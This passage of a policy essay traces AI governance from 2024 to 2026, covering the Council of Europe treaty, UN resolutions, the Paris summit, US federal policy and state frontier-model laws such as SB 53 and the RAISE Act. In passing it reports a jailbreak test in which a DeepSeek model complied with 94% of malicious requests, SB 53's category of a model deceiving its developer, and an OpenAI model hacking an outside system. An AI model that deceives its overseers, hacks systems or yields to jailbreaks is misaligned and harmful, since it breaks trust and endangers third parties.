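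The network completed its first joint guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July 2026. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the British institute, AISI, describes the guidance as advice for independent evaluators on choosing benchmarks, bringing out a model's full abilities, keeping logs and making results comparable. The members plan to work on agents next. The work is slow and rather technical, but an international agreement limiting what models can do would need it, because governments could not enforce a limit that their experts measured differently.

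### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened its AI treaty for signature in Vilnius on September 5, 2024. The United States, Canada, Japan and other non-members had taken part in the negotiations. The treaty is mainly about human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and has no special rules for frontier models.

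The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) requires each party to have measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks of AI systems, including tests before first use where appropriate. If a system could significantly affect human rights, the people concerned must be able to get enough information to contest a decision and to complain to an authority. Parties must also consider whether to ban certain uses. Each party needs an independent body to oversee compliance. Parties must report to one another within two years of joining and periodically after that, but the convention provides for no international inspectors or fines.

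These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other private companies, a government can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks. The treaty's explanatory report allows these measures to be voluntary, so a government could conceivably rely on promises like those made in Seoul. Early drafts had covered public and private bodies alike. The negotiations were confidential, but press reports attributed the change largely to American pressure. Among the parties so far, Norway will apply the main chapters to companies, the European Union will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has opted for other measures.

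Governments do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still comply with international law. The treaty does not cover national defence. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The research exemption matters a great deal for frontier models, because companies train them and do much of the safety testing before release.

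The treaty is not yet in force. By October 2026, twenty countries and the European Union had signed it, but only the European Union had ratified it, according to the Dutch government's treaty register (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The European Union, which ratified in May 2026, is not a member state and does not count towards those three. Fifteen member states have signed, among them Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The treaty takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period, so even if enough signatories ratified in December 2026, it would not be in force before April 2027. The United States signed on the day the treaty opened for signature, but Biden left office without sending it to the Senate.

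### Resolutions at the United Nations

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI on March 21, 2024. The United States drafted it, and more than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it. It encouraged governments to develop "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and to help poorer countries benefit from it. On July 1 the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, co-sponsored by the United States, on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. Both passed without a vote. The two rivals cooperated more than most people expected, but the resolutions were non-binding and left out military AI, so supporting them required little of either country.

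The Global Digital Compact, which governments adopted on September 22 as part of the broader Pact for the Future, had more practical consequences. Governments agreed in the compact to create an independent scientific panel on AI and start a regular global dialogue on AI governance. They took another eleven months to settle how the two would work.

Secretary-General Guterres's advisory board had recommended a panel and a dialogue in its final report a few days earlier. It did not recommend an international agency with inspection powers, although it thought one might become necessary if the risks grew more serious. The United Nations had therefore chosen the least demanding of the institutions that researchers proposed in 2023.

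### The Senate roadmap and the end of the 118th Congress

The Senate group's roadmap of May 2024 was also cautious. The senators supported research funding and a federal privacy law, and asked committees to examine gaps in existing law, AI in elections and AI's effects on workers. For the most capable models, they encouraged better testing methods and asked committees to work out when the government should require tests before release. They did not propose a licensing agency, and civil-rights groups complained that months of forums had produced so few concrete rules.

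The roadmap was not a bill, and the committees had less than eight months before the Congress ended. On July 31 the Senate Commerce Committee approved several AI bills, including the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have established the American AI Safety Institute in law. The Rules Committee had already approved three bills on AI in elections. When Democrats asked for unanimous consent to pass two of them, a Republican objected, and the leaders did not use floor time for a cloture vote.

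Even the institute bill, which imposed no duties on companies, never reached a final vote. Supporters hoped to add it to year-end legislation, but House Republican leaders were wary of anything that might lead to regulation. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's executive order. After Republicans won the presidency and both chambers in November, they had little reason to let the outgoing Senate majority decide AI policy in the lame duck session. The institute therefore continued to depend on executive authority, which a new president could use to change its name and purpose.

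Some states moved faster. Colorado's governor signed a law on AI and discrimination two days after the roadmap appeared. California's legislature passed a bill setting safety rules for frontier models that summer, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

### Institution building or empty promises?

The events of 2024 can be seen as a normal early stage of regulation, in which companies and governments try things voluntarily and legislators later make the useful parts compulsory. The safety frameworks support this view. California's 2025 law, which METR quotes in part, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework with thresholds for catastrophic risk. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has similar provisions. Legislators could hardly have written such rules in 2023, when only a few companies had tried to define an intolerable risk.

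The less favourable view is that everyone, including governments, avoided the difficult commitments. In Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. The thresholds might have covered models that help people obtain chemical or biological weapons, or that evade human oversight. China did not join. The others aimed to have proposals ready for the French summit, but it produced no shared thresholds, so companies had no common standard to meet and nobody outside could overrule them when they relaxed their own.

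The second view seems more accurate for the most capable models. Voluntary measures gave later legislators something to copy, but few have done so. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, the report found that only a limited number of jurisdictions had begun to turn risk management into formal requirements. The plan also relied on the United States to go first, and in November 2024 American voters elected a president who had promised to undo the main federal policy on frontier models.

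## 2025: the United States turns away from global governance

Trump kept that promise on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025, when he revoked dozens of Biden's policies with Executive Order 14148. The AI order was among them, according to the legal database Counsel Stack. By the end of September, his administration had also refused to sign a summit declaration, renamed the AI Safety Institute and changed its mission, and told the UN Security Council that it rejected global governance of AI.

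### The January orders

The revocation made little immediate difference to companies. The Commerce Department had proposed regular reports on the largest training runs in September 2024, but never finalized the rule. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an executive order from that December, describes Biden's policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry". That is a strange description of a reporting duty that applied to a handful of developers, although Biden had also told many agencies to work on guidance that could have led to stricter rules.

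Trump signed a replacement for Biden's order on January 23. The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) makes it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. It gave three of the president's advisers 180 days to write an action plan. They also had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and the agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy. The text is two pages long and does not mention dangerous capabilities. Biden had told the State Department to lead efforts towards an international framework, and Trump did not replace that instruction.

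### The Paris summit

France and India hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 10 and 11. More than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries attended, whereas Britain had limited the Bletchley summit to about 100 people, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to discuss AI adoption and investment, and he announced €109 billion in planned investment in France. His government had chosen the theme of "action" before the American election.

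The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) reflects those priorities. The signatories wanted to narrow the digital divide between rich and poor countries, avoid market concentration, and make AI sustainable. Nine countries founded a platform for AI projects in the public interest, and the signatories welcomed an observatory to study AI's energy use. On safety, they praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the companies' voluntary commitments, and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity". They did not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks, or models that escape human control.

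The published list of signatories has 57 countries, including China, India and Japan, plus the European Union and the African Union. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that the US government gave no immediate explanation. According to CSIS, American officials reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

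Vice President JD Vance came closer to an official explanation in his speech on the second day. According to the transcript *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he told the audience that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. Much of the speech was about Europe. Vance complained that the EU's Digital Services Act made American companies police so-called misinformation, and that its privacy law burdened small firms with legal costs. He said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. Without naming China, he also warned that countries buying cheap, subsidised technology from authoritarian states would let those states into their information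 infrastructure.

Vance asked for international regimes that would foster AI instead of strangling it, so he did not reject international rules in principle. Near the end he said that safety concerns do not "go out the window", a remark that The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, quoted with approval. His best argument was about regulatory capture. He said that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, politicians should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Sceptics had raised the same objection to Altman's licensing proposal in 2023.

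Britain refused to sign for almost the opposite reason. Twycross (2025), a government minister, wrote to a member of the House of Lords that Britain agreed with much of the declaration but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided harder questions about national security. Britain did sign separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, found it difficult to tell what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

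The complaint about practical clarity is hard to accept, since the Bletchley Declaration, which Britain drafted and promoted, was no more practical. The complaint about security is more convincing, because the Paris statement left out the dangers that had most worried governments at Bletchley. Britain also had a diplomatic motive, as Prime Minister Keir Starmer hoped to spare the country from American tariffs and visited Trump in Washington just over two weeks later. Downing Street denied that it was trying to please the Americans.

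Others were disappointed with the summit. The Future of Life Institute had urged countries not to sign because the text was so vague, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity", according to CSIS. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, welcomed the move away from a focus on AI safety but regretted how little governments had agreed.

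### New names for the institutes

Days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The change affected the institute's public image more than its work, because much of its testing already covered weapons and cyberattacks, and it kept its researchers studying how humans might lose control of AI.

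The American institute had a more difficult year. Its director left in February, and Reuters reported that the delegation to Paris did not include its staff. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He gave it four main tasks:

- serve as the main contact in government for companies that want their models tested, and make voluntary agreements with them
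- evaluate abilities that could threaten national security, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry
- assess foreign models, including for hidden back doors and covert influence
- help protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments

The first two resemble the institute's old work. The last is unusual for a testing body and helps explain why CAISI stayed in the international network of institutes while the administration was rejecting other forums.

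Like its predecessor, CAISI tests American models and depends on their developers' cooperation to do so. It also works on standards for securing AI agents and publishes comparisons with Chinese models. In its first such comparison, in September 2025, it used a common technique for getting around safeguards, and the most secure model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The gap is too large to dismiss, but CAISI has a mission to promote American technology, so it is not a neutral judge of a Chinese competitor.

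### The AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, after more than 10,000 people and organisations had commented, according to the R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*. Its three parts cover speeding up innovation, building infrastructure, and leading in international diplomacy and security. The same day, Trump signed an order to promote exports of complete packages of American AI, from chips and data centres to models and applications.

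The passage on international bodies lists the United Nations, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), the G7 and several others that have proposed frameworks for AI. The administration supported cooperation between like-minded countries but thought too many of these efforts had led to "burdensome regulations" or to vague codes of conduct that promote "cultural agendas that do not align with American values". It also accused Chinese companies of trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Its official policy in July was to compete inside these institutions, using America's position in diplomatic and standards bodies to argue for rules that favour innovation and to counter authoritarian influence.

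The plan was also less dismissive of risk than Vance's speech. It said the most powerful models might soon help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and it directed CAISI to test for this. It also called for research on how to understand and control AI systems, and for screening the customers of companies that make synthetic DNA. Much the same dangers had led Biden to require reports from developers, but the new administration wanted to address them through voluntary testing at home and agreements with allies.

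China published its own Global AI Governance Action Plan three days later. The plan gave the United Nations the central role and proposed a new organisation for cooperation on AI.

### At the United Nations

In December 2024 Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired a Security Council meeting on AI, where Britain thanked the United States for its international leadership (Kariuki, *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*). When the Council debated AI again on September 24, 2025, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025).

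In the rest of the speech, according to the United Nations transcript, Kratsios argued that broad overregulation encourages centralisation, which raises the danger that governments will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He listed "so-called existential risk", social equity and climate catastrophism as ideological fixations that hinder progress. He then invited the other members to build their own AI systems with American technology.

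Most other speakers wanted more cooperation. The United Nations' *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It'* summarises calls for international rules from Panama, Sierra Leone and others. China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, supported a central role for the United Nations and criticised "artificially imposed technological barriers", by which he clearly meant American chip controls. Russia doubted whether the Security Council was the right place to discuss AI, because it thought Western countries had too many seats there.

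The next day governments launched the UN's annual dialogue on AI governance, one of the two bodies agreed on in the Global Digital Compact. The American government stayed away, but Microsoft and Meta took part, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. In October the United States called efforts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies "counterproductive" in its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025).

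The administration would not let an international body supervise American AI, but it was willing to use AI to check on other countries' weapons. The day before Kratsios spoke, Trump told the General Assembly that he would lead an international effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with an AI verification system, and that he hoped the UN could play a constructive role. The October statement also predicted that AI would increase confidence in arms-control agreements.

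### Why American policy changed

The change of president explains only part of this turn. American policy changed within days of the inauguration, and Worldcrunch placed the Paris refusal alongside Trump's withdrawals from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. But Trump's first administration endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, so a general dislike of international bodies cannot fully explain the shift. The change of president also does not explain why France moved its summit away from safety while Biden was still in office. Trump may have influenced Britain, which had tariffs to worry about, though the British government's stated objections were quite different from his.

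Officials preferred to explain the change by rivalry with China. On the day of Trump's inauguration, DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on several tests. A week later, alarmed investors wiped almost $600 billion off Nvidia's market value in a day. This probably made the case for racing ahead more persuasive. However, Republicans had promised to repeal Biden's order six months before R1's release, and Trump had signed both January orders before the market panicked. Biden had also treated China as a rival and restricted its access to chips, but his administration still signed the Bletchley Declaration with it. If fear of China had been decisive, America's Asia-Pacific allies would probably have stayed out of the Paris declaration too, but Japan, South Korea and Australia all signed it.

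Companies and investors had more influence than in 2023. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was one of the three officials who wrote the Action Plan. At a March 2025 conference run by the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Vance promised to support innovative companies (*Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit*, 2025). Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, called Vance's Paris speech a "much-needed paradigm shift". Altman, who had asked senators for a licensing agency in 2023, told them in May 2025 that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous.

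Lobbying explains the US government's dislike of regulation better than its refusal to sign the Paris statement. The statement would have cost American companies nothing, and some of them joined the UN dialogue that their government avoided. But lobbying also helps explain policy outside the United States. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had warned in a report to the European Commission in September 2024 that regulation was holding back European technology companies. In Paris, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised to cut red tape, according to AP's *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025), and announced plans to mobilise €200 billion for AI. That same week the Commission decided to withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. In July, dozens of European companies asked for a pause in applying the AI Act, and in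 November the Commission proposed delaying some of its rules. Competition for investment would have pushed Europe in this direction under any American president, although pressure from Trump may have sped this up.

People may also have become less afraid. Two years after the warnings of 2023, hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots and there had been no catastrophe. This would explain why the change began before Trump's election and why it affected several countries. But experts were still worried. Bengio's scientific review appeared shortly before the Paris summit, and companies were beginning to report that their models might soon help novices make biological weapons. Some politicians were worried too. At the Security Council in September, David Lammy, Britain's deputy prime minister, said that superintelligence was on the horizon and warned of new chemical and biological weapons.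 Politicians probably felt less urgency about the subject without having decided that the danger was gone. If so, serious incidents should make them return to it.

The United States could change course so easily because the earlier agreements were weak. Trump could revoke Biden's order with one signature, since no treaty in force or act of Congress prevented it. The EU had a binding law, so the Commission could not suspend the law's obligations by announcement and had to get amendments through the European Parliament and the member states. The weakness of the agreements also helps explain Britain's position, because a government can decline to sign a vague declaration with few consequences, whether it wants more or less. But vagueness also makes a declaration easy to sign, as China and many others found, so it cannot explain why Washington wanted to leave.

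Trump's election therefore seems necessary to explain how fast and hostile the American change was, and nothing slowed it down because there were no binding commitments. Economic competition explains more of what happened in Europe. A Democratic president would probably have signed in Paris and kept Biden's order, but would have faced the same pressure not to burden American companies and lacked the votes for a treaty.

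### The administration's case and the strongest reply

The administration argues first that if AI can speed up medical research and economic growth, rules that slow it down do harm, even if that harm is harder to see than an accident. The harm is greater when there is a rival. Suppose the United States and China agree to limit their most capable models, but nobody can reliably check whether China complies. American companies would obey because courts and journalists would expose violations, while a Chinese laboratory could continue in secret. If it did, China would gain the lead, along with a military advantage and the power to set the technology's standards.

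In the administration's view, international bodies make this worse because they can be captured. China has put years of effort into UN agencies and standards committees, and its companies have proposed facial recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology. In a body where every country has one vote, authoritarian governments can help write rules on what AI may output. A global regulator would also concentrate power, and its bad decisions would apply everywhere. Kratsios added a democratic argument in 2026, saying in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that governance has to focus on the needs of particular people and therefore "must be local". Countries that want American AI can buy it and write their own rules for its use.

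The United States was not facing a global regulator. The Paris statement had no enforcement, and the UN had created only a scientific panel and an annual discussion, neither of which could have delayed an American model. Staying away also makes Chinese capture of these bodies more likely, since China has more influence over meetings that its main opponent does not attend. CSIS described a leadership vacuum that China appeared ready to fill. The administration's own plan had recommended countering Chinese influence within these bodies, which is difficult to do from outside.

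Defenders of the administration can answer that institutions expand their roles. A panel that begins by summarising research may later recommend thresholds, and a dialogue may turn into negotiations, so a government that would oppose those outcomes has some reason to object at the start. This is a fair point about the UN, where the United States would always be outnumbered. It is a much weaker argument against a narrow agreement among the few countries that can build frontier models, because Washington could insist on its own terms.

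Local rules also cannot deal with some of the most serious risks. An American city can decide whether its police may use facial recognition, but it cannot stop somebody abroad from using a Chinese model to design a pathogen. Exporting American technology does not solve that problem, because the Chinese model would still exist. Only China can regulate its own developers, and the United States can influence those rules only by negotiating or applying pressure. Verification is difficult, which is a good reason to refuse an agreement that cannot be checked, but also a reason to develop better methods of checking, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for nuclear weapons while they remained enemies.

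A rule that applied only above a threshold of 10^26 training operations would address Vance's concern for start-ups and graduate students by exempting them. It would fall mainly on the large incumbents he distrusted, although those companies would also be best able to influence how regulators wrote it.

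## 2025: Congress tries and fails to block state AI laws

The Trump administration could reject international rules by refusing to sign or attend, but only Congress could clearly override state laws. Republican leaders tried to get Congress to do so twice in 2025, first through the budget bill and then through the annual defense bill. Both attempts failed, largely because many Republicans outside Washington, and some inside it, wanted the states to keep their powers.

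### The state laws at stake

Three laws dominated the argument. California and New York wrote theirs for developers of frontier models, whereas Colorado was concerned with software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. Only Colorado's was on the books when the Senate voted in July 2025, and Colorado has since replaced it. The terms as of December 2026 are:

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Colorado: SB 26-189 |
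|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties start at $500 million in annual revenue | The same | Companies that make or use software that materially influences decisions on work, housing, credit, insurance, health care, education or public benefits |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model | The same, plus a disclosure statement every two years | Tell people about the software, explain a bad outcome within 30 days, offer human review where commercially reasonable |
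| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergencies | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation | $20,000 per violation |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. It is a milder version of the bill he had vetoed a year earlier, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Large developers, rather than the state, decide how safe their models have to be. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), each large developer writes its own framework, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, and the attorney general can sue if the developer violates it. The developer can weaken the framework,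 but must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. SB 53 therefore made much of what companies had promised in Seoul compulsory, but left them nearly as free to choose what their frameworks say.

SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly. Most categories require death, injury or a catastrophe, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. The exception is a model that deceives its developer outside a test in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law did not cover an OpenAI model's hack of an outside system in 2026. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called that gap a mistake.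 In September 2026 Newsom told state agencies to prepare recommendations on wider incident reporting, mandatory outside verification and emergency shutdown, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). His office announced next steps in November, but the duties in SB 53 have not changed so far.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. It would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She reportedly threatened to veto it or substitute California's text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE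 Act)*. She signed it in December 2025 in return for amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026.

The amended act copies most of SB 53 word for word, but it also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that supervises the developers, charges them for its costs and can add reporting requirements (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The 72-hour reporting period starts once a developer has good reason to believe that an incident has happened, even if it is still investigating. New York dropped an earlier requirement for third-party audits, but Illinois included one in its law of July 2026. Those audits begin in 2028, and the law is otherwise similar to California's and New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

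Colorado's original AI Act, signed in May 2024, never took effect. It would have required developers and users of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care against discrimination and to assess the systems' effects every year. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court, and a federal judge blocked enforcement on April 27 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Less than three weeks later, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement without the duty of care or the yearly assessments. The replacement had passed the state senate 34 to 1 and the house 57 to 6 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Until 2030, the new law requires the attorney general to give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before suing. The xAI case could still delay the law.

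These are a small part of what states do about AI. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* counted fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023, more than 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025. By March 2026 legislators had introduced over 800 more, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited in the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). Most bills do not become law, so the number of bills overstates the number of conflicting rules several times over. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 159 new AI laws in 2025 and another 109 in the first half of 2026. Many are about companion chatbots, health insurers' use of AI, or fake intimate images.

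### The ten-year ban

In May 2025 Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a moratorium on state AI laws to the budget reconciliation bill, the package of tax and spending measures that Trump called the "One Big Beautiful Bill". The moratorium would have barred state and local governments from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions for ten years. The committee made exceptions for criminal laws, for laws that treated AI like any other technology, and for laws that made AI easier to deploy. It proposed no federal rules to replace the blocked laws.

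The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. Some members had not noticed the moratorium. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted yes, admitted in June that she was one of them. She warned that she would vote no on the final bill if the Senate kept the moratorium, according to CNN's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium* (2025). Leaders had to take her threat seriously because the majority was so small.

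Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, made the ban a condition for receiving federal money so that it would comply with the Byrd rule. Under his text of June 5, the bill would add $500 million to a federal programme for extending broadband, and states that wanted a share would have to pause their AI laws for ten years, as Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* explains. The Senate parliamentarian accepted this approach, and Cruz revised the wording to apply the condition only to the new money. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that states could still lose their shares of the programme's original $42 billion.

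The change made the ban harder to defend. Divided evenly, $500 million is $10 million a state, which California could easily refuse. If only that money was at stake, the moratorium would have worked best in poor rural states and hardly at all in the states whose laws worried the industry most. If Cantwell was right and the older grants were also at risk, the ban would have had real force, but senators from rural states would have been risking their constituents' internet connections. Republicans cited both the broadband grants and their own states' AI laws as objections, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025).

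One of those Republicans was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the pause to five years and exempted certain laws, including some on child safety and on the use of a person's voice or likeness. But these laws were exempt only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Child-safety groups pointed out that a company could say almost any law requiring it to redesign a chatbot imposed such a burden.

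Blackburn withdrew from the deal within about a day, saying Congress should not block the states until it had passed its own protections for children and privacy. She then joined Cantwell, the Democrat Ed Markey and the Republican Susan Collins in an amendment to remove the moratorium altogether. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1, during a long series of votes on the budget bill. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who had just announced his retirement, voted to keep the moratorium, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported.

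### Who defeated it

The 99-1 tally makes the opposition look more complete than it was. Cruz himself voted to remove the ban, according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*, and he is unlikely to have changed his mind overnight. Once the compromise collapsed, the moratorium was going to lose, and no senator gained anything by defending it on the record. The outcome had depended on a handful of votes. Republicans held 53 seats and the Democrats were united, so four Republican defections were enough to defeat the moratorium, and Blackburn, Collins and Josh Hawley of Missouri already accounted for three.

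The moratorium had powerful supporters, including Kratsios and Sacks in the White House, and was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Legislators from all 50 states, 40 attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed it, as Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now* notes. Cruz blamed the defeat on China, Newsom and "radical left-wing groups", but did not mention the Republican governors, whose opposition probably mattered most to Republican senators.

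The Republican governors, led by Arkansas's Sarah Huckabee Sanders, objected on the grounds of states' rights. Their party had argued for decades that Washington should leave more to the states, and several of them had signed AI laws of their own. Attorneys general of both parties objected because the moratorium would have taken away some of the laws they use to handle complaints about scams, faked voices and sexual images of real people, without giving the job to any federal agency. Child-safety advocates doubted the promise that federal rules would follow, because Congress had held hearings for years on social media's effects on teenagers and passed little.

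Republican states have kept regulating AI since then. By Brennen's count, 61% of states under full Republican control had passed an AI law by July 2026, compared with 69% of those under full Democratic control. Eight Republican-controlled states and six Democratic-controlled ones passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products in the first half of 2026. Only Democratic states have passed frontier-model laws. A ban limited to those laws might have divided the opposition, but the 2025 text covered nearly all state AI laws.

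### The defense bill

In November, House Republican leaders looked for a way to attach preemption to the NDAA for fiscal 2026. Steve Scalise, the majority leader, confirmed the plan, and Trump endorsed it on November 18. He called for one federal standard instead of 50 state regimes and told Congress to put it in the defense bill or pass it separately.

The Byrd rule does not apply to the defense bill, but the leaders would have needed Democratic votes to get it through the Senate. They also had no agreed text to show wavering members. Staff discussed combining preemption with protections for children or some federal transparency rules, but the committees had not settled these issues in two years, and negotiators had about two weeks to do so.

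The coalition from the summer quickly reassembled. Thirty-six attorneys general wrote to Congress in late November, and Hawley, Sanders and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed the idea. The child-safety argument had also become stronger. In September, parents whose teenage sons had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots had testified before a Senate subcommittee, which made it awkward to propose suspending state chatbot laws. The managers of the defense bill did not want to endanger military pay and weapons programs over the proposal.

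On December 2 Scalise said that the defense bill was not the best place for the measure and that Republicans would look for another. Congress passed the NDAA later that month without it. By then Trump, having failed to get Congress to block state AI laws, had signed an executive order against them.

### The argument for one national rule

Companies complain most about cost. A firm that sells hiring software in 20 states might have to prepare 20 versions of its notices and assessments, and a large competitor can spread that expense over far more customers. Preemption supporters often borrow a 2022 estimate from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from technology companies, that 50 different state privacy laws could cost the economy more than $1 trillion over ten years. Because that estimate covers privacy laws and assumes that every state passes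 its own, it is little help in estimating the cost of state AI laws.

For frontier models, compliance costs look small. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) asked several AI models in 2025 how long a company would need to comply with an earlier version of the RAISE Act. The answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year. The highest estimate is less than a year and a half of one employee's time. At $200 an hour, that would cost about $560,000, or roughly 0.1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. The method is crude, but even a cost ten times higher would not threaten such a company. Complying with a nearly identical law in a second state costs less, since the developer can reuse most of its documents.

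The cost argument is much stronger against laws like Colorado's first one, which would have applied to many ordinary employers and lenders. Technology companies said the law would drive businesses out of the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Nobody can test that prediction, because the law never took effect. But companies spent two years preparing for rules that the state then threw out, which is a drawback of letting states experiment.

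Supporters also argue from interstate commerce. A developer trains a model once and offers it everywhere, so a California rule affects users in Texas, who cannot vote in California. Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois that lawmakers in California, New York and Illinois estimate their states make up about 40% of the American AI market. No serious developer can avoid all three, and Davis Wright Tremaine concluded that they had in effect set a national standard. That conclusion can be read as a complaint or as evidence that the patchwork of state laws is less of a problem than companies feared. The courts offer companies limited help. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork sold in the state even though it mostly affected farmers elsewhere. If large states are setting national policy, Congress is the obvious body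 to take over.

Some opponents of state AI laws argue that American developers will lose ground to China if they face delays their competitors do not. This would be a strong objection to a state licensing system, but it is a weak one to SB 53, which lets a company release a model without waiting for anyone's approval. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes striking advances in mathematics and coding in the year after the law passed. These advances show that SB 53 did not stop progress, but they do not prove that stricter laws would be harmless.

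### The argument for state laws

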